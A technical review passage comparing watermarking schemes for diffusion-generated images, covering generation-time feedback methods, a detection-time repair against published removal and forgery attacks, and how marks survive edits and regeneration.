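The watermark inherits its detector's strengths. VideoSeal's training included heavy cropping, and the guided version kept a capacity of 206 bits on Stable Diffusion 2 images after a 50% crop, while Gaussian Shading kept none. Gesny and colleagues acknowledge that robustness still varies with image content.

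### Previewing the message before the picture is finished

*CLaW* uses a simpler kind of feedback, with no gradients during generation. A trained encoder turns a 48-bit message into an array the size of the latent, and the sampler adds this array during the last 5 of 50 steps, with weights that rise from 1/15 to 5/15. Before each addition, the program decodes the current latent into a preview picture and reads it with the trained message decoder. The decoder gives a probability for each possible value of a bit, and the program averages the probabilities of the correct values. Call this average P. The gain, which multiplies the strength of the next addition, is

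g = min(1.5, 1 + 2 × max(0, 0.98 − P)).

If P is 0.80, the gain is 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so the program adds the mark 36% more strongly than planned. The gain is 1 when P is 0.98 or above, and reaches its ceiling of 1.5 when P is 0.73 or below. The paper also sets a floor of 0.75, which never takes effect because the formula never gives less than 1.

Before the first addition, the latent contains no mark, so P should be near 0.5 and the gain should be 1.5 for every picture. Only the later previews can show which pictures need a stronger mark.

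On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, feedback raised the bit accuracy from 0.983 to 0.993 on unedited pictures and from 0.928 to 0.960 on edited ones. It also lowered the PSNR from 42.2 to 40.0, so the pixel changes were about 28% larger. Since the gain can only strengthen the mark, the improvement may come partly from a stronger mark overall rather than from adding strength where it is needed. A comparison with a fixed mark of the same average strength would separate these two effects.

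### Optimising a mark for each picture

*OptMark* (Xing, Ci and colleagues, 2025) learns a new mark for every image. It adds one array to the starting noise, where it influences the layout, and another to the latent at the 15th of 20 steps, where it influences the details. Both arrays begin as weak Gaussian noise.

The message reader is DINO, an existing image-recognition network that turns a picture into 2,048 numbers. Each of the 48 message bits has its own secret list of 2,048 numbers. To read a bit, the reader multiplies the picture's numbers by that bit's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sign of the total gives the bit.

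In each of 1,200 rounds, the program generates the picture, applies edits, reads the message and adjusts both arrays to make the bits more reliable. Penalties keep the mean, variance and shape of each array's distribution close to those of weak Gaussian noise.

The usual way of computing the adjustments stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes 52 gigabytes of memory for 20 steps and 76 for 30. Xing and colleagues instead use the adjoint method, which reconstructs the sampling trajectory backwards while it computes the gradient. This takes 9 gigabytes for any number of steps.

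On 1,000 unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the bit accuracy was 1.000. The FID rose from 124.3 to 127.4 and the CLIP score fell from 0.369 to 0.363, similar to the changes for Gaussian Shading in the same test. Under ordinary edits, the bit accuracy was 0.993 with both arrays, compared with 0.961 with only the array in the starting noise and 0.984 with only the later one.

### Marking a picture that already exists

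A photographer may want to mark a picture that no diffusion model made. Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion*, developed ZoDiac for this. It relies on the fact that different starting noises can lead to pictures that look the same, and searches for one that contains a Tree-Ring key:

1. Invert the picture to estimate a starting noise.
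2. Write the ring key into the Fourier transform of one layer.
3. Generate a picture from the marked noise and compare it with the original.
4. Adjust the noise to reduce the difference, write the key in again and repeat, up to 100 times.
5. Blend the best result with the original picture.

Starting from the inverted picture, the search takes dozens of rounds, while a search from random noise can take hundreds. For the blend, the program uses the smallest share of the original that brings the structural similarity (SSIM) to 0.92. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and identical pictures score 1. A larger share of the original would improve the picture but weaken the mark.

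The detector is Tree-Ring's, with the same p-value. In a test on 500 COCO photographs, it found 99.8% of the marks at a cutoff of p = 0.1, with a false-positive rate of 6.2%. At a cutoff of 0.01, it found 99.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Correct p-values would have given false-positive rates of 10% and 1%, so the test was stricter than its p-values implied, the opposite of what Gesny and colleagues found. The 0.4% is only two photographs.

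The watermarked photographs had a PSNR of 29.4, well below the scores of about 40 that several ordinary watermarks added to finished images reached in the same test. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut the detection rate to 53.8% at the looser threshold. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that raises this rate to over 99%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 3.4%.

ZoDiac's search can be run with much less computation, because it works almost as well with one denoising step as with 50. With one step, ZoDiac still found 99.2% of the watermarks in unedited pictures. After a combination of nine edits and attacks, it found 49.8%, compared with 51.0% when the search used all 50 steps. With no denoising steps, only the encoder and decoder, it found 0.2% after the same combination.

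### Repairing a latent during detection

PGID (progressive guided inversion and denoising) applies the loop when a provider checks a picture. Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) designed it to counter two "imprint" attacks that Andreas Müller and colleagues published in 2025. Both attacks require one marked picture and a diffusion model similar to the provider's. The attacker inverts the marked picture to estimate its starting noise, n, then uses gradient descent to make small changes to a latent. To remove the mark, the attacker changes the marked picture's latent until it inverts to approximately −n. To forge a mark, the attacker changes an unrelated picture's latent until it inverts to approximately n.

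PGID tries to undo these changes before the detector reads the noise:

1. Invert the suspicious picture in full and save the latent at every step.
2. Run k cycles at the low-noise end of the trajectory. Cycle i inverts the latent by i − s steps, or by none if that number is negative, and then denoises it by i steps. After each inversion step, move the latent z slightly further from the saved latent at the same step: z → z + r (z − z_saved).
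3. Invert the corrected latent in full and look for the mark.

Duong and colleagues use k = 10, s = 1 and r = 0.045 to recover removed marks. The first cycle denoises by one step without inverting, and the fifth inverts by four steps and denoises by five. They use k = 15, s = 3 and r = 0.001 to expose forgeries, with only seven cycles for PRC.

Each cycle therefore removes more noise than it adds. The extra denoising helps because the attacker's changes are small and unlike anything in a natural picture, so the network tends to remove them as noise. The picture's content survives because the low-noise steps mainly affect details. After a removal attack, that content still comes from the marked starting noise, so the cleaned latent again inverts to something close to n. In a forgery, the content comes from elsewhere, so cleaning the latent weakens the mark.

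The push away from the saved latents strengthens the correction. An attack's effect grows with each inversion step, and without the push the corrected latent could drift back onto the path the attacker prepared.

Using equal numbers of steps in both directions (s = 0) gave Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading almost no protection against removal, and gave no scheme any protection against forgery. This makes sense because the first cycle would then invert the latent to exactly the saved one and return it almost unchanged, leaving only tiny approximation errors for the push to amplify. Too large a surplus is also harmful because it smooths away genuine marks.

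Duong and colleagues describe the process as moving latents back into a "watermarked" or "unwatermarked" region. They define these regions by the detector's output and support their explanation with two-dimensional plots of images that share one watermark. The plots are consistent with the explanation but do not prove that the cycles always return a latent to the correct region.

### How well the repair works

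The main tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for both the provider and the attacker, with 100 pictures of each kind. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector found the mark, with ranges covering attacks of 50, 100 and 150 rounds. The nominal false-positive rate was 1% for Tree-Ring and one in a million for the others. The forgeries used COCO photographs.

| Scheme | Removal attack, ordinary detector | Removal attack, PGID | Forgery, ordinary detector | Forgery, PGID | Genuine pictures, PGID's forgery settings |
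|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0.11–0.24 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian Shading | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PRC | 0.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.93 |
| T2SMark | 0.50–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 1.00 |

A test with 400 pictures of each kind gave similar results for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, as did tests in which the attacker used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a different sampler. Forgeries on ImageNet photographs were harder to reject, and up to 12% of the Tree-Ring forgeries and 14% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries still passed.

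The 150-round removal attack was less effective against Gaussian Shading than its result suggests. It reduced bit accuracy to 0.008, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it reversed nearly every sign. A detector that also looked for the message with all its bits reversed would find it easily, though this would double the number of comparisons. T2SMark's detection score ignores the overall sign of the noise, which probably explains why its ordinary detector found more marks as the attack grew stronger.

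An attacker could avoid this by stopping when about half the signs are wrong. A test on PixArt-α, a diffusion model with a different network design, came close to that case. The 50-round attack left Gaussian Shading with a bit accuracy of 0.44. PGID raised it to 0.92 and found the mark in all 30 pictures, so the cycles do more than correct a reversed message.

PGID also helped against two attacks it was not designed for. One forges a mark by imitating the latent of a marked picture, without inversion. PGID cut the share of these forgeries that the detector accepted from 99% to 2% for Gaussian Shading, but only from 77% to 27% for Tree-Ring. The other attack removes Tree-Ring's mark by subtracting a pattern averaged over 5,000 pictures. PGID raised detection after this attack from 10% to 97%. Duong and colleagues say that PGID cannot protect against attacks that rebuild the whole picture,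 since these leave no small change to remove.

Xing and colleagues tested OptMark against the same imprint attacks. No forgery passed. Removal attacks lowered its bit accuracy to 0.937 after 50 rounds and 0.791 after 150, but the detector still found 91.7% of the marks after the longest attack. That detection rate probably allows 1% false positives, because the limit of one in a million used in the paper's main test would require 41 of the 48 bits to match, and an accuracy of 0.791 means only 38 match on average. The attacks also target the starting noise, which OptMark's reader does not use. DINO is public, so an attacker could target its output instead.

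### The error rate of the whole procedure

The provider chooses PGID's settings based on the ordinary detector's result. The provider uses the removal settings if the detector finds no mark but theft is suspected, and the forgery settings if the detector finds a mark in a picture the provider doubts. Either stage can therefore produce an error, and Duong and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the two together.

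An unmarked picture has two chances to test positive, so if both checks have the same false-positive rate, the overall rate is at most double that. For Gaussian Shading and PRC, this limit should hold on average over randomly drawn keys, because the cycles don't use the key and so can't make an unmarked picture match a random key more often than chance.

Tree-Ring and T2SMark lack this protection because their tests set thresholds from the scores of unmarked pictures, apparently after ordinary inversion. The cycles may change those scores, for example by making the recovered noise smoother. A provider would have to run many unmarked pictures through the cycles and set a new threshold.

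The paper doesn't state whether the unmarked pictures also went through the cycles, so its AUC values of nearly 1 after the removal settings are inconclusive. One result suggests they didn't. In the PixArt-α test, T2SMark's 50-round forgeries scored lower than unmarked pictures in over 99% of comparisons after the forgery settings. The scores should have been closer if both groups had received the same treatment, although the groups also differed in that the forgeries were photographs and the unmarked pictures came from a model.

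The forgery settings can only withdraw a positive result, so the only errors they add are rejections of genuine pictures. According to the table, a provider would wrongly reject 4% of genuine Tree-Ring pictures and 7% of genuine PRC pictures. If it checked 1,000 Tree-Ring pictures, 10 of them forged, it would reject about 40 genuine pictures and 9 or 10 forgeries, so about 80% of its forgery findings would be wrong. These errors matter for attribution because a finding of forgery clears the user whose mark the picture carries.

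A separate threshold for this stage could reduce the problem. After the cycles, the AUC for distinguishing genuine from forged pictures was about 0.99 for Tree-Ring and at least 0.99 for Gaussian Shading and T2SMark. But the genuine pictures in these tests were unedited, and people usually compress or resize pictures before sharing them. The paper does not report how often edited genuine pictures pass.

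The settings are another weakness. Duong and colleagues found them by trial and error, and acknowledge that other models and schemes may need different ones. For PRC on PixArt-α, they used a weaker push against the 50-round removal attack than against the longer ones, but a provider could not make that adjustment without knowing which attack had been used. They suggest running several versions of PGID in parallel, but each version would give an unmarked picture another chance to test positive.

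No test involved an attacker who knew about PGID. One who did could include PGID's cycles in the optimisation to find changes that survive them. Tracing gradients through so many steps would normally take a lot of memory, but OptMark's adjoint method shows that memory need not grow with the number of steps. Even without adapting, a forger does better by running the attack for longer. On PixArt-α, the share of Gaussian Shading forgeries that passed PGID rose from 0% after 50 rounds to 7% after 100 and 27% after 150, the longest attack tested. The high detection rates are good evidence that PGID works against the published attacks, but little evidence that it would work against an attacker who adapts.

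### What each loop costs

The table counts denoising and inversion steps for one picture. It understates the computation needed for Guidance Watermarking, OptMark and ZoDiac, which also compute gradients. The times come from different hardware.

| Loop | When it runs | Steps per picture | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | Generation | 148 instead of 50 | – |
| Guidance Watermarking | Generation | 35 to 325 instead of 25 | – |
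| CLaW | Generation | 50, plus five previews | 1.93 seconds instead of 1.83 |
| OptMark | Generation | 24,000 instead of 20 | – |
| ZoDiac | Marking an existing picture | Up to about 5,000 | 45 to 256 seconds |
| PGID | Detection | 138 to 298 instead of 50 | 5.6 to 12.2 seconds instead of 2.0 |

CLaW is the only one of these watermarks whose loop takes little enough compute to run routinely on every picture. Its previews use only the latent decoder and a small message decoder, and the final check takes about 0.01 seconds. Its networks need training in advance, with 40 passes through the COCO training pictures, but one trained pair worked for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.

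Guidance Watermarking and OptMark do their extra computation during generation, then read each picture in a single pass, without inversion. This suits a provider when checks far outnumber generated pictures, though OptMark's 1,200 rounds would still be hard to justify for an ordinary image service. ZoDiac marks pictures slowly and needs a full inversion for every check, so it makes most sense for a small number of valuable pictures.

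PGID adds computation to detection, the step where extra time is hardest for a large platform to absorb. Because the provider can reuse the latents saved from its first inversion, the extra time on an NVIDIA L40 was about 6 seconds with the removal settings and 10 with the longer forgery settings. Duong and colleagues intend PGID only for suspicious pictures. But a provider that wanted to catch every removed mark would have to run it on every picture that tests negative, which includes nearly all pictures on the open web.

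## Survival under ordinary image edits

People compress, resize, crop and filter pictures before sharing them. Some edits change pixel values but leave every object in place, while others move the objects. For a starting-noise watermark, whether an edit moves objects often matters more than how much of the picture it destroys.

### Edits that leave the picture in place

Each position in Stable Diffusion's latent corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Compression, blur, noise and brightness changes alter the latent's values but not their positions, so inversion recovers noise entries in the right places but with errors in their values. *SERUM* reports that, on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a random edit moved the encoded latent by an average distance of 103, and inversion increased this to 117. A distance of 117 over 16,384 entries is a mean squared error of about 0.84, compared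 with a variance of 1 for the noise.

Gaussian Shading tolerates such errors because it needs only the signs and takes a vote over many copies of each bit. JPEG compression stores the fine detail in each 8-by-8-pixel block coarsely, which flips some signs, but the correct copies usually outvote the wrong ones. Cao, Li and colleagues (*WaveMark*, 2026) tested 100 pictures and recovered 99.97% of Gaussian Shading's bits after JPEG compression, 100% after blurring and 99.59% after adding noise.

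Ring keys also survive compression and moderate blur, which mainly remove fine detail and preserve the low frequencies. In *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) detected Tree-Ring in 99.7% of pictures at JPEG quality 20 and 93.6% at quality 10, with a 1% false positive rate. They detected RingID in every picture at both settings.

Added noise damages a ring key more because it disturbs all frequencies, including the low ones. Small brightness changes do little harm, since adding a constant affects only the zero-frequency coefficient. But many tests multiply the brightness by up to six, which turns large areas pure white and erases their content.

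Results conflict on whether Tree-Ring marks survive blurring. Pan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of marked pictures that are detected with the share of flagged pictures that are marked. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67 when half the pictures are marked. After blurring, Tree-Ring, RingID and SEAL scored 0.66 or 0.67, so their marks had probably become undetectable. PRC scored 0.02, while ROBIN and WIND scored 1.00. However, Wen and colleagues could still detect Tree-Ring reliably after a blur with a filter 40 pixels wide. The two groups may have used very different blurs, because the strength of a Gaussian blur also depends on its standard deviation.

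### Edits that move the picture

If someone crops a picture to the central 75% of its area and enlarges the crop to the original size, each side grows by a factor of 1/sqrt(0.75), or about 1.155, so content x latent positions from the centre moves outwards by 0.155x. This shift is less than half a position only where x is below 3.2 both horizontally and vertically, which covers about 40 of the 4,096 positions in a layer. Almost everywhere else, Gaussian Shading's detector decrypts a sign with the wrong keystream bit, so the vote is close to random.

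If the editor instead leaves the kept part in place and paints the rest black, the surviving signs still line up. After a 50% crop with black padding, Cao and colleagues recovered 99.72% of Gaussian Shading's bits. Gesny and colleagues found that the scheme kept no capacity after a 50% crop, probably because they enlarged what remained. Papers call both edits cropping, so their results are comparable only if the rest of the procedure is the same.

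Enlarging a picture also moves a ring key inwards. At a factor of 1.155, a ring of radius 10 moves to a radius of about 8.7, which is a different ring's position. If the crop removes only 5% of the width, the same ring moves by half a position. Yeh and colleagues detected both Tree-Ring and RingID in every picture after a 5% crop, but in only about 10% of pictures after a 10% crop.

Resizing a picture without changing its proportions removes only detail, because the detector first scales every picture to the size the model uses. Changing the proportions can do more damage. When Yeh and colleagues changed one side by 10%, they still detected Tree-Ring in at least 99.9% of pictures, but a 20% change lowered the rate to between 6.5% and 73.6%. The detection rate for RingID stayed above 99%.

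Flipping an image leaves a ring pattern looking the same, and Yeh and colleagues detected both ring schemes in every flipped image. Flipping scrambles a sign-based mark, but the detector can flip the image back and compare a second time. Rotation is harder to handle because the detector doesn't know the angle and the corners of the image are lost or left empty.

### Tree-Ring's results in 2023

Wen and colleagues tested six edits on Stable Diffusion 2:

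- rotation by 75 degrees
- JPEG compression at quality 25
- a random crop to 75%, enlarged to full size
- Gaussian blur with an 8-by-8 filter
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or a tenth of the brightness range
- a random brightness factor between 0 and 6

The table gives the AUC for each edit. The average includes unedited pictures, and the first three rows are watermarks for finished pictures.

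| Scheme | Average | Rotation | Crop | JPEG | Blur | Noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 0.574 | 0.596 | 0.640 | 0.492 | 0.503 | 0.293 | 0.519 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.511 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.706 | 0.517 |
| RivaGAN | 0.854 | 0.173 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.888 | 0.963 |
| Tree-Ring, zeros | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.877 | 0.907 |
| Tree-Ring, random | 0.918 | 0.486 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
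| Tree-Ring, rings | 0.975 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.983 |

These results mostly fit the design of the keys. Rotation defeats the random key but hardly affects the zeros key. The zeros key is most vulnerable to noise, probably because noise gives nonzero values to the coefficients that the key set to zero.

The ring key would work less well in use than its average of 0.975 suggests. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected only 69.4% of marked pictures on average, slightly fewer than the random key (70.2%) and the zeros key (71.5%).

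### Why one group could not reproduce the rotation result

In 2024, Hwang and colleagues repeated two of these tests with the same radius and guidance strength, and nominally the same edits. The AUC under blur was 0.965, compared with 0.999 in the original test. Under rotation it was 0.463, compared with 0.935, so the detector did no better than guessing.

They suggest that rotating the pixels does not necessarily rotate the latent, so the recovered coefficients no longer resemble the key. The problem persisted when they moved the mark to other layers, switched between Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1, and changed the sampler. But the original test had the same difficulty and still detected most of the marks. Yeh and colleagues also obtained AUCs for a ring key of 0.958 after a 5-degree rotation, 0.874 after 45 degrees and 0.999 after 90 degrees. Rotation weakens the mark at intermediate angles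 but does not normally erase it.

A different key is a more likely cause, since the reproduction's 0.463 is close to the 0.486 that Wen and colleagues reported for a random key. Hwang and colleagues describe their key as "a circular key", which could mean rings or a disc of random values. A different key would not explain the lower result under blur, where the random key also scored 0.999, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too. The accidental weakness that Ci and colleagues found in Tree-Ring's key region cannot explain the gap either, since the AUC under rotation was still 0.728 without it.

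Detection after rotation also depends on how the program treats the empty corners. *SERUM* fills them with grey and reports that RingID's detector found 99.9% of marks after random rotations of up to 90 degrees. Yeh and colleagues measured only 0.2% after a 45-degree rotation, but they used StirMark, an older program for testing watermarks, which probably crops out the empty corners.

Their figures support this. Trimming the empty corners from a rotated square image removes about 14% of its width after a 10-degree rotation and 18% after a 15-degree rotation. RingID's AUC was 0.62 at 10 degrees but, oddly, rose to 0.82 at 15 degrees. Plain crops show the same oddity, with an AUC of 0.55 after a 15% crop and 0.83 after a 20% crop. A 90-degree rotation leaves no empty corners, and RingID's detector found every mark in that test.

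### Finding the alignment again

A detector can try to undo the movement before it reads the mark. *IRIS* (2026), a scheme that ties its ring to the picture's content, gives up the rotational symmetry of an ordinary ring key and searches over angles instead, as WIND does. Its detection rate varies fairly little with the angle, though missing corners and recalculated pixels lower it somewhat.

Testing more alignments requires a stricter threshold, just as testing more keys does. Testing rotations through a full circle in two-degree steps takes 180 comparisons, so a false-positive rate of one in a million per comparison could become as much as 0.018% overall.

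GaussMarker writes a ring pattern and a Gaussian Shading message into the same noise. Yang and colleagues say this combination compensates for weakness against geometric edits. GaussMarker also trains a network to restore noise recovered from rotated, cropped and rescaled images. Its designers trained and tested it only with centred crops, but an editor can crop anywhere, so *SERUM* retrained it with crops at random positions.

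### WaveMark: a wider margin for each bit

WaveMark makes each copy of a bit harder to misread. It applies a wavelet transform to each layer of the starting noise, which separates broad patterns from fine ones but, unlike the Fourier transform, keeps track of where they are. A 64-bit message gets 31 copies of each bit, spread over different places and two scales. To write a copy, the provider does the following:

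1. Take the four wavelet coefficients at one secret position, one from each latent layer, and call them c.
2. Use the key to choose four weights a, each +1/2 or −1/2, and compute the weighted sum s = Σ a_i c_i.
3. Combine the message bit with a secret bit. Change the sum to 0 if the result is 0, or to whichever of +sqrt(5) and −sqrt(5) is closer if the result is 1.
4. Multiply the part of c that does not affect the sum by 1/sqrt(2), which keeps the average strength of the noise unchanged.

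For example, coefficients (1.2, −0.4, 0.6, 0.2) with weights (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) give the sum s = 1.2. To write a 1, the provider raises the sum to 2.24, and the coefficients become about (1.54, −0.98, 1.12, 0.84). The detector reads a 1 if the size of the recovered sum exceeds 1.12, halfway between the two targets. An error in the sum must therefore exceed 1.12 to change the reading, whereas in Gaussian Shading even a tiny error can flip an entry that starts near zero. The drawback is that the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian, because ordinary noise would give sums of every size.

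On Stable Diffusion 2.1, WaveMark's bit accuracy was 98.8% after added noise, 100% after blur, 99.8% after the padded crop and after contrast changes, and 99.9% after JPEG compression. Gaussian Shading and T2SMark did about as well, scoring at least 99.5% on every edit. PRC scored between 67% and 82%, probably because its decoder tends to lose whole messages. The wider margin has no clear benefit under ordinary edits, and Cao and colleagues designed it mainly to resist deliberate removal. None of their five edits moved the content, but the detector checks for each copy at a fixed position, so rotation or an enlarged crop should cause much the same problems as they do for Gaussian Shading.

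### SERUM: training the detector on the edits

SERUM mixes one fixed array A of Gaussian numbers into every starting noise η:

η′ = sqrt(1 − α) η + sqrt(α) A.

The program first rescales A to mean 0 and variance 1. With the recommended α of 0.5, half the variance comes from the mark, so any two marked noises have a correlation of about 0.5. This raised the FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 18.4 to 19.2.

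The detector encodes the picture into a latent, without inverting the picture, and runs a small network trained to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, with and without edits. During training, a sampler more often picks the edits that the network currently gets wrong. Data preparation and training took 9.5 hours on an A100. The detector checked 5,000 pictures in 2.5 minutes, compared with 141 minutes for RingID.

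The network learns from training examples to find pictures whose content has been moved. When the designers left rotation out of training, it found only 18% of rotated pictures, and when they left out cropping, it found 56% of pictures that had been cropped and enlarged. Leaving out JPEG compression or blur made almost no difference, and the network still found 99.96% of pictures in both cases. A provider using this method therefore has to anticipate how people will move the content.

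With the full training, the detector found 93.5% of marks even after a crop that left only a quarter of the picture's area, compared with 1.8% for GaussMarker and 0.9% for Stable Signature. Detection was weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, at 81% after rotation and 89% after the same crop. It also fell to 78% after rotation when the system had to distinguish 9,045 users on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In that test, the system chose the right user for 83% of rotated pictures, compared with 99.8% of unedited ones.

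### Five schemes under the same edits

The table uses only *SERUM*'s tests, so the model, edit strengths and false-positive rate are the same for every scheme. It gives the percentage of 5,000 watermarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 that each detector found at a 1% false-positive rate. TrustMark adds its watermark after the picture is generated.

| Edit | TrustMark | Stable Signature | RingID | GaussMarker | SERUM |
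|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Blur, standard deviation up to 2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 87.0 | 49.0 | 92.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 14.8 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Brightness, factor 6 | 35.2 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 99.7 |
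| 64% of pixels removed | 0.4 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Rotation, up to 90 degrees | 4.3 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Crop to 75% of area, enlarged | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| Average | 59.4 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 |

These tests come from the paper that introduced SERUM, and SERUM's detector was trained on the same kinds of edit. GaussMarker's restoration network was not trained on the blur or Gaussian noise used here. The tests also set a separate threshold for each edit, a practice that Gowal and colleagues warn against. Results for Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WaveMark come from tests with other edits or measures, so they cannot be ranked against these columns.

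RingID shows what an average can hide. Its detector found almost every mark after 64% of the pixels were removed, but only 5.5% after a crop that kept 75% of the area and enlarged it. The other eight conditions average 98.9%, and the failure lowers the overall figure only to

(8 × 98.9 + 5.5) / 9 ≈ 88.5%.

If half of the marked pictures on a website had been cropped this way and the rest were unedited, RingID would find about (100 + 5.5)/2 = 53% of them, and Stable Signature nearly all. If half had added noise instead, RingID would find 96% and Stable Signature only 74%. The two schemes have similar averages, but which is better depends on how people edit the pictures. Someone who wants to evade detection can choose the edit that works best, so the lowest figure in the column matters more than the average for resisting deliberate evasion.

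### Does inversion make these marks inherently fragile?

Yeh and colleagues go further and call continued work on latent-based watermarks "mathematically counterproductive". They calculate that inversion can multiply the distance between two latents by as much as

sqrt((1 − ᾱ_T) / (1 − ᾱ_0)),

where ᾱ_0 belongs to the cleanest step. If ᾱ_0 is 0.999, the limit is about 32, so in principle a small edit could cause a large error in the recovered noise.

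But this is an upper limit, and the actual errors may be smaller. *SERUM* found that inversion increased the average distance by only 14%. Yeh and colleagues also prove that an edited picture never leads back to exactly the same noise as the original, but detectors need only an approximate match. In tests, the team still detected nearly all the marks after compression, filtering and slight distortion.

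There is stronger evidence that a provider can't solve the problem just by making the mark stronger. Doubling the strength of RingID's patterns moved marked pictures further from the detection threshold, but it ruined the pictures, raising the FID from 45 to 429. Yeh and colleagues recommend marking finished pictures instead. That avoids inversion but does not guarantee resistance to movement, since TrustMark scored 4.3% under rotation.

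## Survival under regeneration and AI editing

Regeneration adds noise to a finished picture and then uses a generative model to rebuild it. This creates new pixels, whereas compression and cropping work with the existing ones, but the result can look almost the same as the original. Some people use regeneration to remove watermarks, and many AI editing tools use a similar process to change pictures.

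### How the amount of noise affects the mark

Regeneration adds fresh Gaussian noise to a finished latent, using the noising formula from training, then runs the sampler on the result to produce a new picture. The fresh noise holds no information about the original picture, so the model has to generate new content to replace whatever the noise covers. Inversion instead adds noise that the model predicts, so sampling forwards again gives roughly the same picture.

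The schedule's ᾱ_t sets the balance between picture and noise. When it is 0.9, the picture has a weight of 0.95 in the mixture and the noise 0.32. When it is 0.1, the weights are reversed. A large shape spreads over many entries, so its outline can still be recognisable when each entry is mostly noise. Fine texture is lost much earlier, and the model replaces it with plausible new texture. With more noise, lettering, faces and small objects begin to change, and eventually the layout does too.

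Regeneration can erase a faint mark in the fine detail before the picture changes noticeably. A mark that influences the layout should last longer, and removing it by adding more noise makes the copy less faithful to the original.

### A removal guarantee for faint marks

In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration can remove any watermark that changes a picture only slightly, regardless of its design or how good its detector is.

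Let Δ be the distance between the latents of the marked picture and its unmarked original. After noising, each latent follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, and the two centres lie sqrt(ᾱ) Δ apart. At a false-positive rate of f, no detector can then have a true-positive rate above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) + sqrt(ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The limit also holds for the rebuilt picture, provided that the model works only from the noisy latent, because no later processing can restore information that the noise has destroyed.

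Suppose a mark changes each of the 16,384 latent entries by 0.02. The distance Δ is then 0.02 × 128 = 2.56. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 59% when ᾱ is 0.5, 7% when ᾱ is 0.1 and 2.5% when ᾱ is 0.02.

### Why the guarantee does not cover marks in the layout

Starting-noise watermarks change the picture far too much for this limit to be useful. In *CLaW*'s tests, six such schemes had a PSNR between 8.3 and 13.8 decibels against unmarked pictures from the same prompt and seed, which means a typical difference of 52 to 98 brightness levels out of 255. RivaGAN, which marks finished pictures, had a PSNR of about 40 decibels, a difference of about 2.4 levels.

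If the marked and unmarked latents differ as much as two unrelated latents with a variance of about 1 per entry, Δ is about sqrt(2) × 128 = 181. Even at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule, where ᾱ is about 0.005, the formula adds about 12 to Φ⁻¹(f). The limit is then practically 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

If the limit is 100%, this argument can't show that the mark is removed, so its survival has to be measured. The removal guarantee still applies to marks written late in sampling if they change the picture very little. Although the sampler adds CLaW's mark, the guarantee covers it because the PSNR is 41 decibels.

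### How much of the starting noise is still recoverable

*Hidden in the Noise* applied Zhao and colleagues' regeneration method to pictures marked with WIND, which uses the whole starting noise as its key. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered noise averaged 0.888 before regeneration and 0.824 afterwards, compared with 0.000 for unrelated pictures. The standard deviation after regeneration was 0.062, so a picture five standard deviations below average would score about 0.51, just above the proposed threshold of 0.5.

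That comparison has a single regenerated condition, so it doesn't show how much noise the mark can withstand. *SERUM* covers a wider range with seven tests:

- **Compression:** a neural network compresses the picture at its lowest quality setting and reconstructs it.
- **Single regeneration:** a diffusion model rebuilds the picture over the last 12 or the last 30 steps of a 50-step schedule.
- **Repeated regeneration:** the model does this four times with 8 steps or twice with 25.
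- **Guided regeneration:** a model starts from pure noise and follows a description of the original's content and layout.
- **Video:** a model animates the picture, and the detector reads the 19th and last frame.

The table gives the percentage of marks found at a 1% false-positive rate. Each test used 10,000 pictures, except the video test, which used 2,000. The single and repeated tests used a model for 256-by-256 pictures, so they also involved shrinking each picture and enlarging the result. For the last column, the SERUM detector was trained without edited pictures.

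| Test | TrustMark | Stable Signature | RingID | GaussMarker | SERUM | SERUM, no edits in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 57.6 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| 12 steps | 1.3 | 1.3 | 98.2 | 89.3 | 99.7 | 90.6 |
| 8 steps, four times | 0.7 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 65.8 | 99.4 | 87.2 |
| 30 steps | 1.1 | 0.4 | 32.6 | 9.7 | 88.5 | 52.3 |
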